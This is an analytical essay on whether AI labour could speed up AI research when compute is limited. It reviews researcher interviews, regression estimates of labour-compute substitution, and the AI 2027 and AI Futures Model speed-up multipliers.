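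Compute was also the possible limit raised most often in a larger set of interviews. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Compute came up in 11 interviews and data in five. But these researchers were discussing the path to automated research, not what would happen after it, so the count is weak evidence about the size of the eventual speed-up.

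### Ways to save experiment compute

Forethought's interviewers asked about four ways labour might make up for scarce chips. In the table, 1.3 means 1.3 times as fast. The first three columns apply only to the experimental part of a project, and the last to the whole project.

| Researcher | No bugs | Better experiment design | Smaller scale where possible | Better allocation of staff and chips |
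|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 to 2 | Less than no bugs | More than no bugs | About the same as no bugs |
| 3 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 4 | 10 | 10 to 100 |
| 4 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | "Massively" faster | Little effect |
| 5 | 1.05 | 1.1 to 1.15 | 1.15 to 1.2 | 1.05 |

Bugs are the largest source of wasted compute if the term includes experiments that answer a misguided question. Ordinary coding errors waste less compute in large runs, because researchers usually find them at small scale first. Coding errors tend to be more common in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

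The disagreement about experiment design is mostly about how good human researchers already are at it. One interviewee thought that many people choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do. Another suspected that a small share of experiments provides most of the value, so a company that could recognize more of those in advance would learn much more from the same chips. A PhD student interviewed by Field and colleagues doubted that AI would easily learn to do this, since experts with decades of experience struggle with it and machine-learning models tend to learn what is typical rather than exceptional.

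Automated researchers could also watch every run around the clock and stop it once the result was clear. They could tune the software so that each run needs less compute. Researcher 2 guessed that lower-precision arithmetic and changes to architecture, data selection and optimizers might each cut it by a factor of 2. Testing these changes would still take compute.

Some research needs little compute. One interviewee thought that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a particular purpose, was limited more by a lack of talented people than by compute. Improving prompts and the software around a model also takes little compute. Another idea was to have large groups of AI workers solve problems together, and to train the next model on their output.

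The figures in the table do not always multiply to the researchers' overall estimates. Researcher 3's lowest figures multiply to 400, far above the researcher's overall estimate of 20, so the gains must overlap or leave other delays untouched. Researcher 5's highest figures multiply to only about 1.5, well below an overall estimate of 3 to 10, so most of that speed-up would have to come from something else, perhaps better ideas.

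### The same 10,000 chip-hours spent two ways

Suppose a team has 10,000 chip-hours and 64 ideas for improving a training method. Four of the ideas work, but nobody knows which. A full-size trial takes 1,000 chip-hours, and the team already has a run of the unmodified method for comparison.

A hurried team starts ten full-size trials and loses two to bugs, so it tests eight ideas and finds 8 × 4/64 = 0.5 good ones on average.

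A careful team checks its code first, then tries all 64 ideas on small models, at 100 chip-hours per trial. A quarter of the way through, it stops the 48 trials that look worst. Those use 1,200 chip-hours, and the 16 that run to the end use 1,600. The remaining 7,200 chip-hours are enough for full-size trials of the best seven ideas. If those seven include three of the four good ones, the team finds six times as many good ideas as the hurried team. Without early stopping, it would have had enough chip-hours for only three full-size trials.

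But if the small trials gave no information about large models, the seven finalists would be random. The careful team would then find 0.44 good ideas on average, slightly fewer than the hurried team. Laboratories already test ideas in stages, so they have made much of this sixfold gain. More labour would let them write and check code for more ideas in each round, and think harder about which scale to use.

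It therefore matters how well small trials predict large ones, and the evidence is mixed. One of Forethought's interviewees said that training on human feedback works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale are roughly the ones that take the most compute to find and validate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise says that compute could be a bottleneck if improvements depend on scale, but calls the argument only suggestive.

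In the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, one participant said a hard bottleneck would require that, below some size, researchers learn only a tenth as much from an experiment a tenth as large. If they learned more than that, they could always learn more from the same chips by running more, smaller experiments. The other participant found such a sharp loss of information a bit implausible.

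### How far to trust the five answers

Five answers are too few for a meaningful average. Forethought found the interviewees through its own professional networks and considers them most representative of researchers who expect relatively quick progress, which may make the estimates too high. The order of the questions may have made them too low, because the interviewers discussed bottlenecks before asking about the overall pace and read out the list of ways around the bottlenecks only afterwards.

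The researchers' experience also comes from laboratories where people wait for chips. They know what one more colleague adds there, but none of them has worked at a company that had redesigned its research around nearly unlimited labour, so they could underestimate the gain. On the other hand, their estimates could be too high for a real company, because the scenario gives the copies their own chips, whereas Greenblatt's figures imply that automated researchers might take a fifth of the company's compute. I would put more weight on the bottlenecks and remedies the human researchers named, which they know from daily work, than on any of their overall multipliers.

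### Two camps at the CSET workshop

A larger group disagreed just as widely at a closed workshop on automated AI research, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held in July 2025. Participants, including Greenblatt, came from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Toner, Beers and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* (2026) that those with strong views formed two camps. One expected rapid progress towards highly automated research and AI far more capable than people, while the other expected slower progress that would level off with AI still short of people in some key areas.

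Participants often talked past each other because they had different models of automation in mind. Toner and colleagues describe four:

- **Explosion:** AI does a growing share of the research, and the productivity gain rises from perhaps 20 percent to 10-fold, 100-fold and then 1,000-fold. Faster progress soon removes the remaining bottlenecks.
- **Fizzle:** AI also takes over more and more of the research, but the results are too small to drive further gains, and capabilities level off early.
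- **Amdahl's law:** AI automates some work, such as writing code and running experiments, but not, for example, devising new research programmes. The work left to people sets the pace.
- **Expanding pie:** Progress may be very fast, but people keep finding that it requires new kinds of contributions that AI cannot yet make.

Under the Amdahl's law and expanding pie models, people remain essential, so the situation that Forethought's interviewers described never arises. Someone who holds either view could therefore accept Researcher 3's estimate of 20 without expecting anything like it to happen.

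Toner and colleagues doubt that new evidence will settle the dispute in advance, because each side can explain away contrary observations. When AI models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, one side blames a lack of general intelligence and the other blames poor software tools that someone will soon fix. When AI automates more research tasks, one side expects the rest to follow, and the other replies that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check.

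Participants still thought some observations would help, such as whether people at AI companies keep taking on new kinds of work that AI cannot do, as the expanding pie model predicts. It would also help to see how quickly AI moves from engineering to conducting experiments, then to proposing them, and then to setting research strategy. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for proposing experiments or setting strategy, and warned that clear progress on these tasks may come only shortly before full automation.

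They rate three indicators as especially valuable and feasible to collect now: the length of the tasks AI can complete, the impressions of researchers inside the companies, and direct measurements of the pace of AI research. Some companies already track how much compute they need to reach a fixed level of training performance, which is the closest measure of the speed-up itself. If AI took over more of the work but the compute needed fell no faster than before, something other than labour would be holding progress back. A faster fall would be harder to interpret, because companies are adding chips for experiments while they add AI labour.

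## Whether labour can replace compute: estimates from laboratory data

AI companies have been changing their mix of staff and chips for more than a decade, because computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use these changes to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. One of their two estimates implies that a company with fixed compute would gain a great deal from more labour, and the other implies that it would gain almost nothing.

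Their method assumes that each company does its research as cheaply as possible. When compute becomes cheaper relative to staff, such a company buys more compute per employee, and σ determines how much more:

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

Here K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the cost of an employee and r is the price of a unit of compute. If the price of compute falls tenfold relative to the cost of an employee, a company with σ = 2 will use 100 times as much compute per employee, and a company with σ = 0.5 about three times as much. The first company then spends a larger share of its budget on compute than before, and the second spends a smaller share. Whitfill and Wu fit a line to the two ratios, with a separate constant for each company, and its slope is their estimate of σ.

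### The data from four companies

The data run to 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for the Chinese company DeepSeek. One observation per company per year would give 25, but the regressions use 27.

| Quantity | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | The business database PitchBook | Includes staff who do no research |
| Wages | Accounts of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018); job postings and salary websites for the rest | Much of the second group is guesswork |
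| Price of compute | Cloud rental rates for the chips each company probably used | Nobody outside knows the exact mix of chips |
| Training compute | Epoch AI's list of notable models | Repeats the previous year's figure if a company released no major model |
| Research compute | One third of training compute | Same ratio for every company and year |

The last row is the weakest because it rests on one news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year, in which 90 percent of compute went to experiments, implies a ratio of research to training compute of nine to one, which is 27 times higher. The two figures probably count different things as training. If the ratio is wrong but constant, the error affects only the constant term, not σ. If experiments took a growing share of compute as chips became cheaper,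 the true σ is higher than the estimate, and if they took a shrinking share, it is lower.

### Why the price of an experiment reverses the answer

In the baseline model, labour and compute are strong substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58 and a standard error of 0.34. With equal weights on the two inputs, a hundredfold increase in labour would raise research effort about 35-fold.

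The second model replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning trials close in size to the company's largest training runs. This number is research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller trials. If trials a thousandth of full size are good enough, the factor is 1,000. The factor doesn't affect the estimate of σ as long as it stays constant. The estimate is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing unless experiments increase too.

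An invented example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes 10 times cheaper relative to staff, a company's largest training run grows 1,000-fold, and its research compute per employee grows 100-fold. In the baseline model, a tenfold fall in the relative price of compute has raised compute per employee 100-fold, so σ is 2. But each near-frontier experiment now needs 1,000 times as much compute, so it costs 100 times as much relative to an employee, and the company can run only a tenth as many experiments per employee. In the second model, a hundredfold rise in the relative price of experiments has reduced experiments per employee only tenfold, so σ is 0.5.

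A further problem with the second estimate is that all its information about σ comes from headcount. Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a third of training compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments is the same in every year by construction. At a given amount of training compute, companies did not employ fewer people when staff were relatively expensive. In the model, this implies that companies could not replace people with experiments, but a rush to hire in a booming industry could produce the same pattern. The model explains 98 percent of the variation in the data, but a close fit means less when training compute appears on both sides of the equation. Whitfill and Wu warn that assuming a constant ratio of research to training compute could make this estimate badly wrong.

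### How firm the two estimates are

Whitfill and Wu repeat both regressions with different data and methods. The last row of the table uses the general wage for skilled workers where each company is located to correct for influences that might raise both a company's wages and its use of compute. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Data or method | Baseline σ | Near-frontier-experiment σ |
|---|---|---|
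| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The results are qualitatively similar in the right-hand column but not in the left, although Whitfill and Wu describe them as similar in every case. When they calculate compute prices differently, σ falls to 0.89, which makes labour and compute mild complements instead of strong substitutes. A hundredfold increase in labour would then raise research effort about 7-fold, not 35-fold. The estimate for 2020 onwards is also within one standard error of 1. The errors in brackets are probably too small, because they are based on differences among only four companies. When Whitfill and Wu allow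 for their own uncertainty about the data, the errors on the main estimates rise to 0.66 and 0.42.

The baseline also leaves out better algorithms, which make experiments cheaper just as better chips do. Counting them would move the estimate of σ closer to 1 but not past it. If algorithmic efficiency rose three percent for every one percent fall in the relative price of compute, the estimate would fall from 2.58 to 1.40. The second model doesn't need this correction, because better algorithms reduce the cost of training runs and experiments by the same proportion.

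Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the models. The baseline uses better data, but adding training compute to the regression changed σ completely, which should not have happened if the baseline were correct. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, partly because it is unclear whether larger training runs require more compute for experiments. Both models treat all employees alike, so neither estimate measures what a company would gain from researchers who think faster or better.

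### Epoch's ceiling and Davidson's replies

People who expected a compute bottleneck had earlier borrowed σ from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI used an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing, from a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval. They argued that compute would become a bottleneck in an acceleration driven by software alone before efficiency had improved tenfold, though they acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research. Tom Davidson reconstructs their argument in his Forethought note on compute bottlenecks. With ρ = −0.4 (roughly σ = 0.7) and equal weights on labour and compute, even unlimited labour could make progress at most about six times as fast as today.

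The table compares that value with Davidson's preferred range of −0.2 to 0, again with fixed compute and equal weights.

| ρ | σ | Speed-up with 100 times the labour | With 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 316 | none |

For the first hundredfold increase in labour, Epoch's value gives a speed-up of about 4 times and Davidson's range gives 6 to 10 times. This gap is modest by the standards of this subject and becomes large only if AI labour keeps multiplying. The two sides therefore disagree much more about how far research could accelerate than about the initial speed-up when AI takes over.

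Davidson replies that AI research is more flexible than manufacturing. For example, AI researchers can run small-scale experiments, and a washing-machine factory has no equivalent. He also argues that compute matters only because it lets researchers run experiments, and that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. The number of experiments, supposedly a fixed input, therefore grows as research succeeds. This argument holds only if those experiments remain informative as the best models improve. If researchers need near-frontier experiments, the gain cancels out, as it does in Whitfill and Wu's second model. Davidson doubts that they need these, since progress has continued as near-frontier experiments have become scarcer.

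The CES formula also assumes that the most constrained part of research limits overall progress. Davidson suggests, however, that companies have several separate routes to better AI, such as improving the software around a model or having models generate training data, and need only one that uses little compute. They would then move their labour to the route with the highest σ. This is plausible for the first gains, but to sustain a large speed-up, that route would have to keep producing improvements.

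Making researchers better might also substitute for compute more easily than adding researchers. The Forethought note mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every employee were as good as the best one, and the median answer was six times. Labour can in principle replace compute entirely, though not in practice, because researchers with unlimited time could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads.

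Overall, Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective compute could rise at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. This forecast is much more cautious than his long list of replies might suggest.

### One slow researcher with a modern compute budget

Greenblatt objected that both sides had assumed equal weights without asking where companies now are on the curve. He imagined a world with today's chips and only one AI researcher, Bob, who is as capable as a typical employee of an AI company but thinks ten times more slowly. If Bob applied the formula to his own position with equal weights, he would conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress only about fourfold, yet real laboratories are obviously far more than four times as fast as Bob.

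Davidson replied that Bob would have no reason to use equal weights. Bob could not use the chips he had, so nobody in his world would pay for more, and labour would clearly be the scarce input. At real companies both inputs seem valuable, since the best researchers earn very high salaries and researchers keep asking for more chips.

The formula supports Davidson here. Suppose ρ is −0.4, the weights are equal today, and Bob supplies a thousandth of today's effective labour. One percent more labour would raise his research effort by 0.94 percent. Today's laboratories would be about 200 times as fast as Bob, and his ceiling would be about 1,200 times his present speed, rather than four or six times. Bob's case shows that the weights have to suit the starting point, but it doesn't show that σ is high.

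Greenblatt's historical argument is harder to answer. He pointed out that compute has grown far more than labour since 2012 without either becoming useless. Davidson agreed that this makes values of ρ below −0.2 hard to defend if compute is the right input. Greenblatt added that if labour and compute were poor substitutes, companies should spend a smaller share of their budgets on compute as chips get cheaper, but they seem to be spending a larger one. The same reasoning gives Whitfill and Wu a σ above 1 in their baseline.

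Davidson's answer resembles their second model: companies have to spend ever more on compute just to keep the number of near-frontier experiments constant. So the informal debate and the regressions depend on the same unsettled question of how large an experiment has to be before researchers can trust the result.

Greenblatt could also imagine a different kind of ceiling, in which more compute always helps but the additional benefit of labour stops growing at some point, however much compute there is. A company could then progress rapidly with new chips and still gain little from automation. He found this somewhat plausible but doubted the implication that labour would eventually become useless even if compute grew along with it.

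### What past growth says about each input

Another approach divides past progress between the inputs according to how fast each one grew. Cunningham and colleagues collect most of the growth rates below. The growth rate for OpenAI's staff comes from Epoch AI, as cited in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025).

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
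| Staff at leading AI laboratories | 2 to 3 times |
| Staff at OpenAI | 1.6 times |
| World supply of AI chips, by computing capacity | 3.3 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency of pretraining | 3 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency of the entire training process | 3.5 to 10 times |

Useful labour grows more slowly than headcount. Greenblatt considers a company that triples its staff every year. Because the new staff are less able on average and need time to learn the work, he thinks this is about as good as doubling the staff at equal quality. After also allowing for duplicated work and coordination, he estimates that the increase is worth about as much as making the existing staff 1.3 times faster. This implies a parallelization exponent of about 0.38. He had earlier used an exponent of 0.7, which gave a figure of 1.6 times faster.

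Greenblatt compares this with compute that quadruples each year. Under a Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights, compute would account for about 84 percent of the growth in research effort, compared with 56 percent if every new employee counted in full. He concludes that growth in compute has driven the large majority of recent progress.

But this is weak evidence of how much progress would speed up if labour grew quickly. On his figures, making the whole staff 50 times faster would add as much labour in one step as 15 years of tripling headcount. Compute has grown a lot and effective labour only a little, so the record contains much more information about compute.

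Whitfill and colleagues go further and treat experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. If that were exactly right, full automation with fixed compute would produce no speed-up (a factor of 1). They call the assumption contestable, and make it partly to simplify a forecast of how slower compute growth would affect the length of tasks AI can complete. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of task length. They test the link between training compute and task length on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, but this test cannot show whether labour matters to research.

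In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add labour with an exponent of 0.67 and find that halving compute growth would reduce the growth of task length by about 45 percent instead of 50. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff grew slowly in their data, so it doesn't show that labour is unimportant. With the same exponent, a hundredfold increase in labour would raise research effort 22-fold.

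The exponent of two-thirds for labour is in doubt. Whitfill and colleagues credit it to Ho and Whitfill, but a summary of that work, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), assigns two-thirds to compute. Labour's exponent would then be about a third, and a hundredfold increase in labour would raise research effort only 4.6-fold. Whitfill and colleagues' forecast for slower compute growth would hardly change, but their forecast for automation would fall by almost four-fifths.

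### Progress that depends on scale

Algorithmic progress is hard to measure. Researchers usually estimate it as the improvement in capability that growth in training compute does not explain. This works if a better algorithm multiplies the value of compute by the same factor in small and large training runs. But a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that the factor depends on the size of the run. Pretraining efficiency has improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models, or about 8-fold and 98-fold over five years.

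Part of what looks like algorithmic progress therefore depends on having more training compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capability is C = min(A, T) · T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If a company's T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A from 100 to 200 has no effect on capability until the company has more training compute. AI researchers there could discover better algorithms very quickly without improving the company's models.

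Even a less extreme version would reduce the gain from a speed-up. Ten years of progress in one year would raise efficiency 9,500-fold if it normally grows 2.5-fold a year, but only 58-fold if it normally grows 1.5-fold. A company whose largest training run stayed the same size might get closer to the 58-fold gain. Josephson's finding that the most valuable improvements at scale are also expensive to discover adds to the concern.

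Cunningham and colleagues also give a more hopeful explanation, which is that progress at small scale may have been slow partly because companies put little effort into it. They knew they would soon have more compute, so they had good reason to look for methods that work best in large runs and little reason to improve small ones. If their compute stopped growing, researchers could look for different methods, as academic laboratories with few chips already do. Nobody has measured how much of the slow progress is due to a lack of effort.

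### Why inputs that grew together are hard to separate

Suppose that labour grows 2.5-fold a year, compute 3.3-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. One Cobb-Douglas model gives labour an exponent of 0.9 and compute 0.1, with returns to total research effort of 1.16. Another gives labour 0.1 and compute 0.9, with returns of 0.94. Both models match these growth rates exactly. But if labour rises 100-fold while compute stays fixed, research effort rises 63-fold in the first model and only 1.6-fold in the second.

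The same difficulty affects σ. If labour and compute had always grown by the same percentage, their ratio would never have changed, and every value of σ would fit the data equally well. Whitfill and Wu try to avoid this by using prices, but relative wages and training compute have also risen together, so it is hard to tell which of the two caused a change in the ratio.

Experiments could separate the effects of labour and compute. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying both labour and compute, using AI systems for the additional labour to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both.

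The managers would have to answer very precisely. With equal weights, doubling labour raises research effort 1.33-fold if σ is 0.5, 1.41-fold if σ is 1 and 1.46-fold if σ is 2, and few managers could tell those apart. Ten times the labour would raise it 1.8-fold, 3.2-fold and 4.3-fold respectively, which an experiment might distinguish.

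## The AI Futures Model: coding labour, experiments and research taste

Forecasters cannot separate the effects of labour and compute using the historical record, so those who need numbers have taken them from surveys and their own judgement. Kokotajlo and Lifland did this in April 2025 to estimate how fast research would go in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research. They have since replaced that calculation with a more detailed model, which separates the labour of carrying out experiments from the skill of choosing them.

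### The AI 2027 multipliers

Kokotajlo and Lifland held training compute fixed and defined four milestones. At each of the first three, the company can use 5 percent of its compute to run 30 AI agents for every human researcher, and each agent works 30 times as fast as the company's best person. The multiplier is the speed-up in algorithmic progress.

| Milestone | Ability | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
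| Superhuman coder | Carries out experiments as well as the best engineer | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does all AI research as well as the best researcher | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceeds the best professionals by a similar margin at every cognitive task | 2,000 |

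The 5 comes from multiplying several guesses. The largest is a factor of 1.5 to 3 for concentrating chips on the most valuable project. At present, a team that received all the company's chips instead of a fifth of them might go only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while the team wrote code. If coding took almost no time, the team could go about five times as fast. Smaller experiments and less waste each add a factor of 1.2 to 2, and more elaborate experiments add a factor of 1.1 to 1.5. But copies of one AI share the same blind spots, which reduces the product by up to a fifth. The result is about 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered to 5.

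A similar list for the superhuman AI researcher gave 417. They thought this felt too high and turned to surveys.

Researchers who work 30 times as fast have a thirtieth of the compute per subjective year. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that they would progress at 0.6 times their present speed with a tenth of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 0.4 for the leading companies, whose research needs more compute, and extrapolated to 0.22 for a thirtieth. Multiplying 0.22 by the 30-fold gain in working speed gives a speedup of about 7. They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for raising everyone to the level of the best, then reduced the product to 26 for lack of diversity.

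Their other survey method started from the answers in Forethought's five interviews, which average about 5. They doubled this to convert overall progress into algorithmic progress, then multiplied by 2.5 for quality, as before. This gave 24, and they settled on 25.

The close agreement is only partly reassuring, because both methods use the same 2.5 and an error in it would shift both results equally. The 2.5 comes from the survey of eight researchers, who thought a company staffed entirely by its best people would progress about six times as fast as one staffed by its median people. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a real company, which already has some of the best, would get half of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The method that listed the mechanisms one by one gave an answer 16 times higher, which they rejected on intuition.

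The eight researchers' median answer was 3.25 for skill at choosing experiments alone. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such steps above the best human, so the multiplier rises by 3.25 squared, or about 10, from 25 to 250. A further factor of 8, another rough estimate, gives the 2,000.

### Coding labour from people and AI

In December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published the AI Futures Model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The new model moved their median date for full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because it estimated smaller speed-ups from partly automated research. Their earlier forecast of that date had counted only labour as an input to software progress. Adding experiment compute delayed the date by about a year.

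The model starts from a large number of coding tasks. For each task i,

G_i = H_i + η_i · K_i

- G_i is the total labour on the task.
- H_i is human labour.
- K_i is the compute that runs AI coders on it.
- η_i (eta) is how much labour each unit of that compute provides. It is zero until AI can do the task, and then rises as AI improves.

The company divides its people and its coding compute among the tasks in the most productive way. Total coding labour is then

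L = [average of G_i^(−2) over all tasks]^(−1/2)

This is a CES function with an elasticity of substitution of a third, so abundant labour on one task does little to make up for scarce labour on another. Suppose AI could do half the tasks in unlimited quantity and the human engineers all moved to the other half. Each remaining task would get twice as much human labour, and total coding labour would rise 2.8-fold. If AI could do 90 percent of the tasks, total coding labour would rise 32-fold. Human labour stops limiting the total only when AI can do every task.

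The forecasters then apply a parallelization exponent of about 0.5 to convert parallel coding labour, L, into what they call serial coding labour, L^0.5. Multiplying coding labour by 100 therefore has the same effect as making the original coders 10 times faster. Like the Jones law, the model has no separate term for speed, so an AI coder that works 100 times as fast as a person counts as 100 coders.

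### What 100 times the coding labour achieves

Coding labour and experiment compute together determine experiment throughput, X:

X = [a · (L^0.5)^ρ + (1−a) · (C^0.65)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

C is experiment compute, and a is the weight on labour. The median value of ρ is −0.155 (σ ≈ 0.87). The exponent of 0.65 gives compute diminishing returns too, so doubling the number of chips multiplies the effective compute input by only 1.57.

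In this formula, how strongly compute limits progress depends largely on how much research would slow down with a tenth of the experiment compute and how fast it would go with unlimited coding labour. The forecasters polled AI researchers about the first. For the second, the forecasters' 90 percent interval runs from 2.0 to 201 times the present rate. At the low end, automating all coding could at most double the pace of research.

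The weight a follows from this ceiling. If the uncertainty is lognormal, the middle of the interval is about 20. With ρ = −0.155, that requires a weight of about 0.37 on labour and 0.63 on compute. A tenfold cut in compute would then reduce throughput to 0.38 of its present level, close to the 0.4 that Kokotajlo and Lifland used for *AI 2027*.

With these values, suppose coding labour rises 100-fold while compute and research taste stay the same.

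| Stage | Calculation | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Coding labour | | 100 |
| Serial coding labour | 100^0.5 | 10 |
| Experiment throughput | [0.37 × 10^(−0.155) + 0.63]^(−6.45) | 2.1 |
| Research effort | 2.1 × unchanged taste | 2.1 |

The parallelization penalty first reduces the gain by a factor of 10, and scarce compute then removes most of what remains. Even without the penalty, throughput would rise only 3.9-fold.

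Most of the second loss comes from the low weight on labour. If ρ were 0 with the same weights, throughput would rise 2.4-fold instead of 2.1-fold. The exact value of ρ matters more for very large increases in coding labour, although throughput approaches its ceiling slowly, rising 3.9-fold with 10,000 times the labour and 6.1-fold with a million times.

The gain from 100 times the coding labour depends heavily on the guessed ceiling for unlimited labour. With ρ unchanged, a ceiling of 2 would reduce the gain to 1.2, and a ceiling of 201 would raise it to 3.3.

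### Research taste

An early simulation by Lifland, set out in *Pseudocode for the model*, represents research taste as a number. The simulation has 10,000 possible experiments that differ in how long they take and how much they are likely to improve the algorithms. A team with a taste of 4 picks four at random and runs the one with the largest expected improvement per week of the researchers' own work.

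Such a team runs better experiments than other teams, though not more of them. The size of this advantage depends on how widely experiments vary in value. If all experiments took equally long and their values were lognormally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 on the natural-log scale, the best of four would typically be worth 2.7 times as much as the median experiment, and the best of 100 about 12 times as much.

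In the AI Futures Model, taste is a single number, T, that multiplies throughput:

research effort = T · X

This puts taste outside the CES formula. Doubling taste doubles research effort however scarce chips are, whereas doubling coding labour raises it by much less. The model therefore makes the strong assumption that a shortage of compute doesn't limit the gains from better taste.

The forecasters assume that research taste is lognormally distributed among human researchers, with the median at 1 and the 99.9th percentile, a little over three standard deviations higher, at 3.7. They checked this shape with a survey of 12 people, which they advise readers to take "with a huge grain of salt". In the median answers, one standard deviation of skill brought about the same proportional gain near the top of the range as across the whole upper half, as it would in a lognormal distribution.

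In the model, AI research taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute multiplies by a given factor. The forecasters estimated this rate indirectly, from how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on various other measures. The rate has more influence than any other parameter on the modelled time from automated coding to superintelligence.

As AI improves, its judgement replaces that of every researcher with less taste, and the company's taste is the average after these replacements. On the figures above, an AI with the median researcher's taste raises the average by only 12 percent, because half the staff already choose better experiments. An AI at the 99.9th percentile raises it 3.4-fold. Combined with 100 times the coding labour, the AI with median taste would increase research effort 2.4-fold and the one at the 99.9th percentile about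 7-fold.

Research effort then improves software efficiency, S, according to the Jones law:

Ṡ = S^(1−β) · T · X

Here β (beta) measures how much harder further improvements become as efficiency rises, and 1−β corresponds to Jones's φ. In Lifland's median case β is 0.315, so after a tenfold improvement in efficiency, the same research effort produces about half the growth rate. But better algorithms also give AI better research taste. In the same case, taste grows with effective compute to the power 0.248, so a tenfold improvement in algorithms raises it about 1.8-fold, which makes up for most of the added difficulty.

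### Speed-ups at the milestones

With Lifland's median parameters, the model gives a speed-up of 1.1 for the AI systems of late 2025. For comparison with the *AI 2027* multipliers, the table below applies the new equations to that forecast's workforce of 30 times as many agents, each 30 times as fast. The lower figures treat speed like additional headcount, as the model does, while the higher ones exempt speed from the parallelization penalty. Both are initial speed-ups, because they leave out the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

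| Milestone | *AI 2027* multiplier | New equations, same workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 3 to 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 10 to 15 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 130 to 200 |

The new figures are all somewhat lower but follow a similar pattern. Nearly all the increase after the first row comes from research taste. A superintelligent AI researcher would be more than nine standard deviations above the median human, which implies a research taste of 3.7 cubed, or about 51.

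One commenter doubted this extrapolation because nobody knows whether a researcher so far above the median could find ideas 50 times as good. The forecasting team replied that the model caps taste, which makes growth slower than exponential. The exponential form is a good approximation only around the human range. The last row is therefore much less certain than the first two, and the cap on taste would lower it.

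The new model also replaces the superhuman coder with a less demanding milestone, the Automated Coder. A company with this AI could dismiss all its human programmers and, using 5 percent of its compute, still write code as fast as they would have without AI. By then, the gain from people and AI working together would be larger.

In its update for the second quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting organisation that develops the model, gives a coding speed-up of 32 at this milestone in the median case. Kokotajlo uses 20, because he and his co-authors expect the true figure to be lower. On the December parameters, experiment throughput rises 1.8-fold if 32 means 32 times as many programmers, and about threefold if it means programmers who are 32 times as fast. On either reading, coding could speed up far more than research.

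In the same update, Lifland raised his median estimate from 2.1 to 2.3 for the rate at which AI taste improves, and from 3.7 to 4 for the best researchers' taste. Kokotajlo kept his estimate of 3 for the rate of improvement, and Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, chose 2.69. With top taste at 4, an AI equal to the best researchers would raise the company's average taste 3.6-fold instead of 3.4-fold.

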